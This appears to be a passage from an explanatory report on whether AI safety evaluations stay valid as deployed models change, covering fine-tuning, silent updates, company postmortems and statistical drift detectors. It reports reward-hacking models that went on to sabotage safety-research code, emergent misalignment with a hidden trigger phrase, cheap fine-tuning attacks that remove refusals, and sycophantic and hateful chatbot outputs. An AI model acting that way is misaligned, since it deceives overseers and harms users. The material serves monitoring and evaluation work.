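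An improvement can make faults harder to find. Suppose the old system might have been terrible or excellent, and a test of a few thousand demands would have exposed a terrible one. The developer then fixes the worst faults, so a system that would have failed once in ten demands now fails once in 10,000. It is better, but it is now likely to pass the test. If the old distribution of failure rates is still used as the prior, a clean test almost rules out the bad cases, when the improvement may have made their failures too rare for the test to detect.

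The difference grows with the length of the record. In one of their examples, the old system's expected failure rate is about one in 1,000, and the assessor is sure that the new system is no worse. After 100,000 tests without a failure, using the old distribution as the prior gives an expected rate of about nine per million, while the worst case consistent with the same beliefs is 26 per million.

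How to choose a value for φ is still an open problem. Littlewood and colleagues knew of no case where anyone had estimated it numerically. They suggest that it should be above a half for bug fixes, because programmers more often improve a program than make it worse. They also warn that a more reliable component can make the whole system less reliable if the component's specification misdescribes what the system needs. They say the belief that Ariane 5 was no more demanding than Ariane 4 was misplaced, and their mathematics applies directly to that belief, with two environments in place of two systems.

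### Relying on a predecessor model's tests

With every new model, AI developers face the question of whether earlier test results still count. Testing a model thoroughly for dangerous abilities can take outside experts weeks, and companies release new versions every few months. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies sign voluntarily, exempts some models from certain requirements. According to *Overview of the Code of Practice*, signatories should publish summaries of their safety frameworks and model reports when needed to reduce risks, unless a model qualifies as "similarly safe or safer". *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, an encyclopedia article, adds that a company may also skip independent external evaluation if it can show that its model is similarly safe to one that already complies, based partly on comparable benchmark performance.

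Applying an old test result to a new model assumes that the new model is no worse than the old one, and how plausible that is depends on the property tested. New models are usually meant to be more capable. If the old model failed to help testers design a weapon, the developer's success in improving it is a reason to doubt that the new one would fail too. The old result can still help if the old model was far from dangerous and the new one scores about the same on general tests of ability, but it is of little use if the old model only just failed.

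For safe behaviour such as refusing harmful requests, the developer normally intends the new model to be at least as good as the old one. The obvious way to check is to rerun the old test, which is quick if the company has kept the January requests and the scoring method. When a test is this easy to repeat, there is seldom a good reason to rely on the predecessor's result, which is more useful as a baseline. If both versions answer the same requests, the team can see where the new one fails and the old one didn't. If it finds no such case in 300 requests chosen at random, the rule of three puts the rate of new failures below 1 per cent for requests of that kind.

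The old result matters more when a test is expensive to repeat, such as a trial with human volunteers. To carry it over, a developer has to argue that whatever changed could not have affected the result. For ordinary software this is sometimes easy, because engineers can trace which parts of the program use the part they edited. Nobody can do this reliably for a language model, in which the same parameters contribute to many behaviours.

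### How far a small amount of training can spread

Fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples, is a common way to adapt a model to a new job. Experiments since 2023 have shown that training on one subject can noticeably change a model's behaviour on others.

Xiangyu Qi and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten examples of harmful answers, for less than 20 cents. The share of harmful requests it complied with rose from under 2 per cent to almost 90 per cent. This was a deliberate attack, but fine-tuning on ordinary instructions and answers that contained nothing harmful also weakened the model's refusals, though much less. A customer who fine-tuned the model for a harmless purpose could therefore lose some of the safety that OpenAI had tested, without noticing.

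In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues described an effect they called emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers contained undisclosed security flaws. The resulting model also behaved badly in conversations unrelated to code, giving dangerous advice and sometimes declaring that AI should enslave humans. On a selected set of questions, about 20 per cent of its answers were of this kind, compared with none of the original model's. *Nature* published a version of the work in January 2026, with rates of up to 50 per cent for some models.

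The subject of the training data did not predict the result. A control experiment used the same flawed code, but the user requested it for a computer security class, and the effect disappeared. A developer who looked only at the answers in the two datasets would have had no reason to think one was riskier than the other.

Repeating the old test might not have revealed the problem either. Betley and colleagues' model still refused most openly harmful requests, so the January test might have given nearly the same result. They also trained a version that behaved badly only when a particular phrase appeared in the conversation. Anyone who tested it without the phrase would have found almost nothing wrong.

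In November 2025, researchers at Anthropic reported a related result from training closer to what companies use for their products. A model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks went on to sabotage other work, including code for safety research. After further safety training on ordinary conversations, it behaved well in tests that resembled conversations but still misbehaved when working as an agent.

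These experiments don't show that every update is dangerous. In most of them, the researchers chose training data they thought might do harm, and companies usually add safety training and run tests before a release. The damage can also be easy to undo. In 2025, OpenAI researchers found that a few hundred good examples restored normal behaviour in a model with emergent misalignment. A cautious developer could reasonably believe that a routine update probably did no harm. But it is hard to see how the subject of the training data alone could justify 99 per cent confidence, and raising confidence from 80 to 99 per cent can require much more testing, as the figures for self-driving cars show.

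After fine-tuning, a short but varied retest is more useful than a long repeat of one old test. If a model answers a certain kind of question badly 20 per cent of the time, it has about a 1 per cent chance of getting through 20 independent questions of that kind without a bad answer. It is hard to know which kind of question will reveal a problem, so the retest should cover subjects far from the training data, and tasks as well as conversations. If only the model has changed, old tests of a separate filter that blocks a fixed list of words still count, as long as the new model's replies reach the filter in the same form.

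## What changes in a deployed AI system after testing

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. A company can also change how an assistant behaves without changing the weights. An assistant may therefore differ in several ways between January and July, though the product usually keeps its name.

### The layers behind a product name

Many companies let customers request a model by an alias, a general name that points to whichever version the company currently recommends. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026), a study of what AI companies disclose about such changes, found that the Chinese developer DeepSeek had kept the alias deepseek-chat since May 2024 while moving it through ten documented releases in nineteen months. The alternative is a snapshot, a fixed version with its own name that customers can call again.

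Whoever runs a model also chooses its numerical precision. Storing each weight with fewer digits makes the model cheaper to run, but it slightly changes the model's calculations and sometimes changes its replies. Together AI, which hosts other developers' models, says it serves OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b in a compressed format called MXFP4. Its competitor Groq serves the same model without disclosing the precision.

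The serving software runs the model across many chips and picks each word of a reply from the probabilities the model assigns. A fault in this software can spoil the replies of a good model. The company also sets how long the model reasons before it answers, and less reasoning usually means worse answers to hard questions.

An employee can rewrite the system prompt, the assistant's standing instructions, in minutes. Safety classifiers, the filters that screen requests and replies, can differ between services. For the OpenAI models it sells through its Azure cloud service, Microsoft turns on a content filter by default that OpenAI's own developer service doesn't have. A refusal test may therefore give different results on the two services, even with the same model snapshot.

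Large services also use routers to send each request to one of several models or groups of servers. None of the nine companies that Abraham and Bucknall studied reveals the route in its responses, so a customer can't tell whether two replies came from the same system.

A system that uses web search or another form of retrieval can behave differently even when the company changes nothing. In July 2025, xAI explained why its new model, Grok 4, was giving a strange answer when users asked for its surname. Grok 4 had no surname, so it searched the web and found a viral meme in which Grok had called itself "MechaHitler" (Willison, 2025). A test before the meme spread would have found nothing wrong. Outside tools raise the same problem. If the assistant also stores notes from earlier conversations, two customers can get different behaviour from the same product on the same day.

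### ChatGPT between March and June 2023

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), an early study of such changes, drew wide attention and a good objection. It compared the March and June snapshots of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, the models behind ChatGPT, on the same questions. In one task, deciding whether a number was prime, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0 to 51.1 per cent, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6 to 76.2 per cent. The instructions asked for step-by-step reasoning. GPT-4 supplied it in March, in replies averaging 638 characters, but mostly skipped it in June, when its replies averaged about four characters.

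In AI as Normal Technology's *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor disputed many readers' conclusion that the study proved GPT-4 had become less capable. The first version of the study had asked only about prime numbers, so a model that always answered "composite" would score zero. When they added 500 composite numbers, they found that GPT-4 had almost always guessed "prime" in March and "composite" in June. In their view, neither snapshot was really checking for divisors, so the behaviour had changed without any loss of ability.

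Chen and colleagues later added 500 composite numbers, and the accuracy figures above come from that larger set. Accuracy still dropped, but this doesn't settle the argument. Narayanan and Kapoor had chosen composites with no factor below 30, so none could be identified by its last digit. Chen and colleagues drew theirs at random from the composites between 1,000 and 20,000, about two thirds of which end in an even digit or a 5. Calling those numbers composite and everything else prime would score about 84 per cent on such a set, almost exactly GPT-4's result in March. GPT-4 may not have used that rule, but its score isn't evidence that it could do better than the rule.

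Narayanan and Kapoor expected a model's capabilities to last longer than its behaviour, because capabilities come from the expensive first stage of training and behaviour comes from fine-tuning, which companies repeat regularly. If so, evidence from January about what a model can do would stay valid longer than evidence from January about what it does. The difference is probably smaller now, since developers also use later training to improve capabilities. Narayanan and Kapoor also accepted that a change in behaviour could affect a customer whose software relied on the old behaviour as badly as a loss of capability would.

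### Three failures that companies explained

Companies rarely publish detailed accounts of changes that went wrong, but three did so in 2025. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes faults that made its Claude models give worse answers in August and early September. On 5 August, some requests to the model Sonnet 4 began going to servers meant for much longer inputs. This affected 0.8 per cent of requests at first. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic distributed traffic made the problem much more common, and it affected 16 per cent of requests in the worst hour on 31 August. A user whose request went to the wrong server was likely to have the next one sent there too, so some people had a much worse experience than others.

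The other two faults began on 25 and 26 August. The second was a wrong setting on one type of chip, which occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. The third came from an attempted repair. The software had sometimes discarded the most probable next word because parts of the calculation ran at different precisions, and engineers had added a workaround in December 2024. In August they fixed the precision problem and removed the workaround, which had also been hiding a fault in another step. That step then sometimes returned completely wrong results.

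Anthropic's usual benchmarks, safety evaluations and trial releases to small groups did not reveal the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read. Users began complaining in early August, but their reports looked like normal variation in feedback, and Anthropic began investigating only late in the month. It fixed the routing on 4 September, 30 days after the fault began.

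Repeating an old test might well have missed the routing fault too. Suppose a model fails 5 per cent of test questions normally and 25 per cent on the wrong servers. If 0.8 per cent of requests go to the wrong servers, the overall failure rate rises to 5.16 per cent. A test of 1,000 questions has a standard error of about 0.7 percentage points, far too large to detect an increase of 0.16 points.

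OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a failure that involved the model's weights. An update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, made it flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive actions. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thinks that together these changes weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting flattery.

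The update generally did well on the standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no release test for flattery and went ahead with the update. The safety tests that could block a release mostly concerned malicious users, so a model could pass 1,000 conversations like the January team's and still be prone to flattery.

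OpenAI began releasing an update to ChatGPT on Thursday 24 April 2025. It had not announced the update beforehand because it expected users to find the change fairly subtle. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes widespread reports of excessive flattery. OpenAI recognised the problem by Sunday from these reports and its own monitoring. It changed the system prompt that night to reduce the harm and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

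On 14 May 2025, someone changed the system prompt of xAI's Grok chatbot on the social network X without authorisation, directing it to give a particular response on a political topic. Users who asked about business software received comments on "white genocide" in South Africa. According to xAI's statement in VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*, the change had bypassed the company's review process. heise online's *Manipulation of the system prompt* reports that users noticed the fault and that it lasted a few hours. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* (2025) reports that xAI had also blamed an employee's unapproved edit in February, when Grok briefly suppressed sources critical of Musk and Donald Trump.

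After May, xAI published Grok's prompts and set up a round-the-clock monitoring team. But a software update on the night of 7 July restored old instructions, and Grok began posting antisemitic replies and praise for Hitler. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior' and blames 'MechaHitler'* (2025) quotes xAI as saying it saw the replies the next morning. The update was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the bot. xAI removed instructions to observe the effect and traced the behaviour to a few lines, including one that told Grok to match the tone of the post it was answering. In the statements these outlets quote, xAI mentions no tests of either prompt before it went live.

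People noticed the most visible faults fastest. Grok's outbursts took hours to notice and GPT-4o's flattery took days, while Anthropic took weeks to recognise a fault that made some answers worse. A slight weakening of refusals on rare requests could go unnoticed for even longer, because few users would report it. An assessor can't use these three incidents to estimate how often harmful changes happen, because they include only changes that somebody caught.

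### Claude Code in 2026

In a similar episode in spring 2026, users complained for weeks about Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. An AI executive at the chip maker AMD called it "unusable for complex engineering tasks" (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes.

| Change | In effect | What testing had shown |
|---|---|---|
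| Less reasoning by default | 4 March to 7 April | slightly worse results, much less waiting |
| A bug that kept deleting earlier reasoning after a session had been idle for an hour | 26 March to 10 April | code reviews and automated tests found nothing |
| An instruction to keep replies short | 16 to 20 April | no loss in several weeks of testing |

None of these changes affected the API, the interface through which other companies' software calls the models directly. A customer who checked Claude through the API would have found it unchanged, while programmers who used Claude Code were getting worse results.

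Anthropic's staff didn't find the bug at first through their own use, partly because an unrelated display change suppressed it in most of their sessions. Anthropic later ran a broader set of tests on the instruction to keep replies short, and one of them showed a 3 per cent drop. The earlier test results were correct for the tasks they covered. Anthropic now plans to run a broad set of tests for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and to have more of its staff use the version that customers get.

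### What outsiders can verify

Customers learned about these failures because they were noticeable and the companies decided to explain them. Abraham and Bucknall asked how much an outsider could find out in ordinary circumstances. They define a silent update as a change that materially affects what users experience, without a public disclosure tying it to a named version and date. A change to the safety classifiers can therefore be a silent update even if the weights stay the same. Anthropic told Claude Code users about the reduced reasoning in a message within the product, which shows that even a disclosed change can make an old test result misleading.

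They scored nine companies that offer their own models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, on 29 questions about matters such as version names, change logs and safety reports. The average was 16.4 out of 37 points, with OpenAI highest at 23 and Meta lowest at 8. They also scored seven companies that host models on four questions, and six of these got three points. The totals give a detailed version name and a developer notification similar weight, so the separate findings are more useful:

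| What the company provides | Companies out of nine |
|---|---|
| Version names or dates on its models | 9 |
| Numerical results of safety tests | 7 |
| Documentation of a version that customers can fix in place | 5 |
| A list of which snapshot each alias currently means | 2 |
| A safety report that names the exact snapshot tested | 1 |
| A way to match a served response to the evaluation that describes it | 0 |

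OpenAI's report on GPT-5 gives safety scores for gpt-5-thinking and gpt-5-main. Developers can call a snapshot named gpt-5-2025-08-07, but the report doesn't say which snapshot produced the scores. Anthropic is the only company that names the snapshot, although some of its figures for dangerous capabilities are the highest across several internal versions. Even with Anthropic, an outsider has to trust that the weights, system prompt and classifiers now in use are the ones the company tested.

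Only three or four of the nine (the study gives both figures) document changes in how existing versions behave. None of the seven that also run a chatbot discloses which snapshot the chatbot uses. Six have terms of service that forbid or could discourage independent benchmarking.

Abraham and Bucknall argue that it is technically possible to supply the missing link between test results and the version tested. The hosting company Replicate labels each version with a code computed from its contents, so an evaluator who records the code can later check whether the version has changed. But a company can disclose only the changes it knows about. Anthropic could not have announced its routing fault on 5 August, because nobody there had noticed it yet.

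The scores are based on public documents and ordinary customer access, so a low score means that outsiders can't verify something, though the company may still keep careful records internally. One person did all the scoring, and a co-author checked whether the evidence supported each score but did not score the companies independently. Meta's service was hard to examine because access was restricted for part of the study.

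To replace vague legal phrases such as "substantial modification", they propose three triggers:

| Trigger | Event | What the company must do |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Scores or refusals shift beyond a set limit, or a new dangerous ability appears | Repeat the full evaluation |
| Drift | Replies to a large fixed set of prompts shift beyond a set limit | Update the documentation |
| Component | The company changes the system prompt, classifiers, retrieval, routing, tools or reasoning budget | Disclose the change within a fixed period |

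The component trigger is the easiest to apply because the company only has to record what it did. The other two require someone to keep running tests, and a company could tune its model to the known tests while the model's behaviour changed elsewhere. The GPT-4o update might have met the drift trigger, since the model's replies changed noticeably. But it would have required a full evaluation only if the fixed tests had detected flattery, and OpenAI's tests did not. The proposal does not specify the numerical limits.

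### Systems that learn while people use them

In all of these cases, a test result belonged to a definite version that the company could go back to. That is no longer true with continual learning, in which the model's weights keep changing during use. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes a hypothetical programming assistant called CodeBot that learns from users' reactions. Evaluators find that it refuses to write malicious software, and the developer releases it. Some users push back when it refuses, often for legitimate reasons, and are more satisfied when it gives in. Training on their satisfaction gradually makes refusals rarer. Six months later, the evaluators' report no longer describes the current model, although nobody attacked it or decided to weaken it.

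Composer, a coding model from the software company Cursor, already comes fairly close to continual learning at scale, which the initiative thought in January 2026 was still some way off for leading models. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how the developers collect users' reactions, adjust the weights, run a set of tests and release the result, as often as every five hours. Each release is still a fixed version with its own test results, but at that pace there would be about 1,750 releases a year. If each had to do only about as well as the one before, a loss of a hundredth of a point each time would go unnoticed and add up to more than 17 points in a year. Comparing every release with the same fixed baseline would reveal the decline.

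The training can also reward unwanted behaviour that the developers didn't foresee. Jackson and colleagues found that Composer had begun to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. They noticed through monitoring that it was making fewer edits, and changed the reward.

An agent can learn without any change to its weights. In *Learning on the Job* (2026), an agent turned feedback on customer-service tasks into written rules for particular situations and consulted them later. Its performance improved although only the stored rules had changed. The rules also helped when a different model read them, so replacing the model would not return such an agent to its original state.

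The Oxford initiative considers memory less worrying than changes to the weights, because people can delete a harmful document but don't know how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from a network. But test results don't stay valid any longer just because memory is easier to repair. If the January team tested with an empty memory, its result applies to a new customer, but someone who has used the assistant for six months has a different system. OpenAI found that stored memories sometimes made GPT-4o's flattery worse, though it had no evidence that they generally did.

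One response is to update the system only in separate releases, so that each test applies to a fixed version. *Physical AI* (2026), which discusses robots that learn during long use, recommends collecting their experience, updating the model offline, and checking old skills, new skills and safety constraints together before each release. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) warns that evidence of growing capability is not evidence of safety, so a test showing that an agent has improved at its job can't replace the safety check.

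For models that change continuously, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests logging what they learn, monitoring them throughout their use, and limiting how far they may drift from the tested state before they must be retested. A limit on weight changes may give little protection, since a small amount of fine-tuning can remove most of a model's refusals. Limiting changes in behaviour requires repeated testing, and a model that also learns from those tests may learn to pass them without becoming safer.

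The initiative also suggests separating the parts that implement safe behaviour from the parts that learn, or checking directly whether the mechanisms behind refusal are still present. With either approach, some evidence would still count after an update, but researchers don't yet have reliable methods for either in a model that keeps changing. Memory is easier to handle because evaluators can save a copy of its contents with each test result, and run the test on both new accounts and ones people have used for months.

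## Checking whether the system is still the one that was tested

The company may not announce every change it makes to the assistant between January and July, and repeating the whole January evaluation may be slow or expensive. Asking the assistant a few fixed questions in July and comparing its answers with its January replies takes less time and money. The questions don't have to concern harmful requests, because the aim is only to find out whether the system has changed.

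For this check, somebody has to save a set of replies in January, because nobody can collect them later unless the company still offers the old snapshot. If the model's weights are published, an auditor can run the model and produce new reference replies at any time.

### Comparing two sets of replies

A language model usually picks each token (a word or piece of a word) at random from the probabilities it has calculated. Even an unchanged assistant therefore rarely gives the same long reply twice. What should stay the same is how probable each possible reply is. If P(y | x) is the probability in January of reply y to prompt x, and Q(y | x) is the probability in July, the hypothesis that nothing has changed is

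P(y | x) = Q(y | x) for every prompt x in the check and every reply y

Statisticians call this a two-sample problem. A test rejects the hypothesis that nothing has changed when the two sets of replies differ by more than chance would easily explain. Its false alarm rate is the probability of rejecting when nothing has changed, and its power is the probability of rejecting when something has.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, applied this idea to language models. Their test works as follows.

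1. Choose about 25 prompts. Gao and colleagues asked models to continue short passages from Wikipedia in five languages.
2. Collect about ten replies per prompt in each period.
3. Pair up replies to the same prompt and count the positions at which both have the same token. Average this count over pairs of January replies, over pairs of July replies, and over pairs with one of each.
4. Add the first two averages and subtract twice the third.
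5. Shuffle the replies at random between the two periods, recalculate, and repeat many times. If fewer than 5 per cent of the shuffles give a result as large as the real one, conclude that the system has changed.

Suppose that, on average, two January replies agree at 12 of 50 positions, two July replies also agree at 12, and a January reply and a July reply agree at only 9. Adding the two within-month averages and subtracting twice the cross-month average gives 12 + 12 − 18 = 6. If the system had not changed, the result would be close to zero.

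Gao and colleagues tried the test on models they had altered by lowering the numerical precision or adding a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern that marks text as machine-written. With ten replies per prompt, the median power was 77.4 per cent, though the test was much weaker against the mildest reduction in precision. It also detected fine-tuning more than half the time after 42 training steps, even when the training data was computer code and the prompts came from Wikipedia. An auditor can therefore detect fine-tuning without guessing the subject of the fine-tuning data.

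"Model Equality Testing: Which Model Is This API Serving?" reports an audit of 31 endpoints in the summer of 2024. An endpoint is one model as served by one company. The companies said each endpoint served one of four Llama models whose weights Meta had published. The test flagged 11 endpoints because their outputs differed from those of Meta's weights. Some differed more than a different model's outputs would have. Each audit cost less than a dollar.

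### Reading the probabilities directly

A model's text contains fairly little information about the probabilities used to generate it. If the probability of a first token falls from 60 to 58 per cent, an auditor who sees only the chosen tokens needs thousands of replies to notice. Some services also return log probabilities for the most likely tokens, and an auditor can see the same shift in those values.

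These log-probabilities fluctuate even when the model stays the same, because a server processes each request alongside others, and a repeated request may run on a different chip. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) therefore averages them over repeated requests.

1. Send the single letter "x" and ask for one token of output, with the log-probabilities of the 5 to 20 most likely tokens. Do this ten times in each period.
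2. Average each token's log-probability over the January requests and, separately, over the July requests. If a token is missing from one of the lists, use the lowest value in that list.
3. Calculate the average gap between the two periods:

S = (1/n) Σ |January average for token i − July average for token i|

where n is the number of different tokens that appeared.

4. Shuffle the requests between the periods, as before, to see how often chance alone gives an S this large.

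A one-letter prompt is enough to detect a change because most changes to a model alter all its calculations slightly. Longer prompts of up to 33 tokens improved detection by only about one percentage point.

To measure sensitivity, Chauvin and colleagues made 290 altered versions of five small models by fine-tuning them, deleting weights or adding random noise. They scored each method by how often it gave a higher reading for an altered model than for an unaltered one, so that guessing would score 0.5. Log-probability tracking scored 0.915 overall and could detect a single step of fine-tuning on one conversation. It did worse on LoRA, a popular form of fine-tuning that needs fewer computing resources and changes the weights much less.

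The main drawback is access. Of 710 endpoints that responded on OpenRouter, a gateway to many companies' models, only 23 per cent returned log-probabilities.

### Prompts on the border between two answers

Some of the same researchers then looked for a method that needs only text. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) use "border inputs", prompts for which two or more tokens are almost exactly tied as the most likely reply.

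The method depends on temperature, the setting that controls how much randomness goes into the choice of tokens. At temperature zero, a model should always choose the most likely token. If one token has a clear lead, a small change to the model leaves the answer the same, so the auditor can't detect it. If two tokens are tied, the answer varies from one request to the next, and a tiny change can make the model choose the same one every time. As the temperature approaches zero, small changes provably become undetectable with prompts that give one token a clear lead and, with almost no exceptions, ever easier to detect with prompts that produce a tie.

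Exact ties should hardly ever occur, but rounding and server noise make near-ties behave like ties. To find them, an auditor sends many one-token prompts, each three times at temperature zero, and keeps the prompts whose answers vary. The auditor then samples five of these prompts 50 times each as a reference.

A later check sends each of the five prompts three more times and compares the answers with the reference. A prompt with two equally likely answers gives the same answer three times in a row a quarter of the time, so a check that used only one prompt would often raise a false alarm. All five would do this in only about one check in 1,000. A search of up to 2,000 prompts found at least one border input for 73 to 78 per cent of 131 commercial endpoints, depending on the length of the search and the kinds of request counted.

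| Method | What the service must return | Score on small changes | Published cost of hourly monitoring for a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model equality testing | text | 0.67 | $146 |
| Repeating 100 algebra questions | text | 0.88 | $332 |
| Border inputs | text at temperature zero | 0.90 | $2.20 |
| Log-probability tracking | log-probabilities | 0.92 | $0.14 |

These figures come from the developers of the last two methods, and the border-input score comes from a later benchmark with more models and a wider range of changes. The difference between 0.88 and 0.92 is also within the margin of error. The costs are based on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 prices and cover different amounts of testing. The $0.14 pays for one request an hour, so collecting ten new replies takes ten hours, while the $2.20 pays for a complete check of 15 requests every hour.

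Cost hardly matters for a single check in July. Checking against stored replies costs about 17 cents with model equality testing and well under a tenth of a cent with either of the last two methods. Log-probability tracking is the best choice if the service returns log-probabilities and somebody recorded them in January. If the service doesn't return them, border inputs are the best substitute.

### How often 189 endpoints changed

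Because the costs were so low, Chauvin and colleagues could check 189 endpoints from ten providers every hour for more than four months in 2025, for a combined 42.8 years of observation. Log-probability tracking found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year.

If changes come at that constant rate, the probability that an endpoint has not changed since its test is about 81 per cent after three months, 65 per cent after six and 42 per cent after a year. The average endpoint was in the study for less than three months, so the one-year figure is an extrapolation.

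The rate varied widely between providers. The last column applies each provider's own rate to the six months from January to July.

| Provider | Endpoint-years | Suspected changes | Changes per year | Chance of no change in six months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fireworks | 4.1 | 9 | 2.2 | 33% |
| Lambda | 3.2 | 6 | 1.9 | 39% |
| Nebius | 8.2 | 7 | 0.9 | 65% |
| Chutes | 13.0 | 11 | 0.8 | 66% |
| xAI | 2.8 | 1 | 0.4 | 84% |
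| OpenAI | 6.9 | 0 | 0 | see below |
| All ten | 42.8 | 37 | 0.86 | 65% |

OpenAI's endpoints may still change, even though no changes were detected in 6.9 endpoint-years. By the rule of three, that record is compatible with a rate of up to 3/6.9, or about 0.43 changes per endpoint per year, at 95 per cent confidence. At that rate, an endpoint would have only about an 80 per cent chance of going six months without a change. Even this bound assumes that the 19 endpoints are independent, although one update to a company's servers could change all of them at once.

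An assessor should be cautious about using 0.86 for any particular assistant. Chauvin and colleagues counted a change only when the difference between two successive days exceeded a fixed minimum and was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. This would miss many small changes, and a slow drift might never meet these criteria.

The changes were also concentrated, with 34 of the 37 affecting models with published weights, which many companies host and adjust to save money. The study checked models through their developer interfaces, so it provides little evidence about an assistant with its own filter and standing instructions. Such an assistant could well change more often.

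Nobody knows how many of the 37 were real changes to a model, either. When the researchers asked about earlier suspected changes, xAI and Fireworks didn't reply, and Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, although Nebius said it makes changes regularly. One detection at Chutes probably came from a superficial change in how the service converted the model's output into text.

A smaller study with border inputs suggests that the rate depends a lot on the endpoints and the method. Chauvin and colleagues followed 53 mostly cheap endpoints for 23 days and found eight lasting changes, or about 2.4 per endpoint per year. With so few events, the true rate for such endpoints could be anywhere from about 1 to 5. One of the eight changes is confirmed in the public change log of the hosting company Together AI, which had redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a newer 14-billion-parameter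 one.

### What a silent detector shows

Suppose a customer has run one of these detectors for six months, since January, without an alarm. From the pooled rate alone, the customer would give the system a 65 per cent chance of being unchanged. The detector had a 90 per cent chance of catching a change if there was one, and a 1 per cent chance of raising a false alarm at some point in the six months if there wasn't.

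An unchanged system would then produce no alarm with probability 0.99, and a changed one with probability 0.10. The likelihood ratio is 9.9, and Bayes' rule gives

0.65 × 0.99 / (0.65 × 0.99 + 0.35 × 0.10) = 0.95

The detector's silence therefore makes the customer 95 per cent confident that the system is unchanged, up from 65 per cent. This silence is stronger evidence than an absence of news reports, because a detector checks on schedule. An alarm would have been even more informative, leaving only a 2 per cent chance that the system was unchanged.

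The result depends heavily on the detection rate, which has to account for every kind of change that might have happened. If 30 per cent of changes occur in parts of the assistant that the detector never tests, a detector that catches 90 per cent of the others catches only 63 per cent overall. When it reports no change, confidence that the assistant is unchanged rises to only 83 per cent. If the detector catches one change in ten overall, confidence is 67 per cent, hardly better than without a detector.

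The 1 per cent false alarm rate also has to apply to the whole six months. If each daily check independently had a 1 per cent chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one by July would be about 84 per cent.

### Watching without raising too many alarms

The 2026 paper *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* describes sequential monitoring as detecting a change point in a stream of measurements. An auditor wants to notice a change quickly while limiting false alarms, but a more sensitive alarm usually produces more false alarms.

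In *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, Richter, He and colleagues (2024) control false alarms with an imaginary bet. The bettor starts with $1. Before each batch of replies, a small neural network trained on earlier batches sets a bet on how the two versions' scores will differ. If nothing has changed, the bet is fair, so no strategy can expect to make money, and the chance that the bettor's total ever reaches $20 is at most 5 per cent. The auditor raises an alarm at $20 and can check the total as often as convenient.

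This test compares scores for a chosen behaviour, so it is more relevant to safety than a test of whether the replies are the same. Richter and colleagues tried it with a toxicity score on three models that they had fine-tuned to remove their safety training. For Llama 3, the test detected even the least altered versions in almost 80 per cent of runs, usually with hundreds of prompts. Its false alarm rate stayed below 5 per cent. An auditor can also set a tolerance so that a harmless shift in the scores does not trigger an alarm.

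An auditor can also record a behavioural fingerprint of the endpoint at regular intervals. In *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026) send 800 short prompts from a fixed list and turn each reply into a set of numbers that represents its content. They compare each new fingerprint with the first one and add up the evidence over time. The prompts can stay the same for all models, whereas an auditor may have to find border inputs again after every change.

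In controlled trials, the first fingerprint taken after a change was enough to detect a new model version, lower precision or different serving software. A small temperature change, from 0.7 to 0.6, took 18 fingerprints to detect. Leshin and colleagues monitored the model Kimi K2 at several companies in November 2025. The endpoint run by its developer, Moonshot, was completely stable, but nearly every fingerprint from DeepInfra triggered an alarm, so a DeepInfra customer can hardly tell which version an old test covered.

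Fingerprints can also use questions with only a few possible answers. For example, different models favour different numbers when asked to pick one at random. In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) ask five such questions 50 times each and compare the answers with a stored reference of 1,000 per question. They tested this on 16 recent models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. For the four models they priced, an audit cost between 0.3 and 4.8 cents and was right more than 99.5 per cent of the time when the task was to distinguish the claimed model from a completely different one.

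The audit also sometimes flagged the right model when only its settings or system prompt had changed. That is a false alarm for someone checking whether a reseller is substituting another model, but a customer relying on the January test would want to know about either change.

### What matching replies leave open

A detected change may have no effect on safety. In December 2025, Leshin and colleagues' system raised an alarm about an endpoint run by Parasail, and the company confirmed that it had moved to another hardware provider after a machine failed. The size of a change is also only a rough guide to its effect. Gao and colleagues found that the distance between endpoints explained only about 39 per cent of the variation in how much their accuracy differed on programming tasks. An alarm is a reason to rerun some of the January requests and check whether refusals have suffered.

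A very small change can matter too, as fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples showed. Log-probability tracking might well detect a change of that size, but it could have trouble distinguishing it from harmless training.

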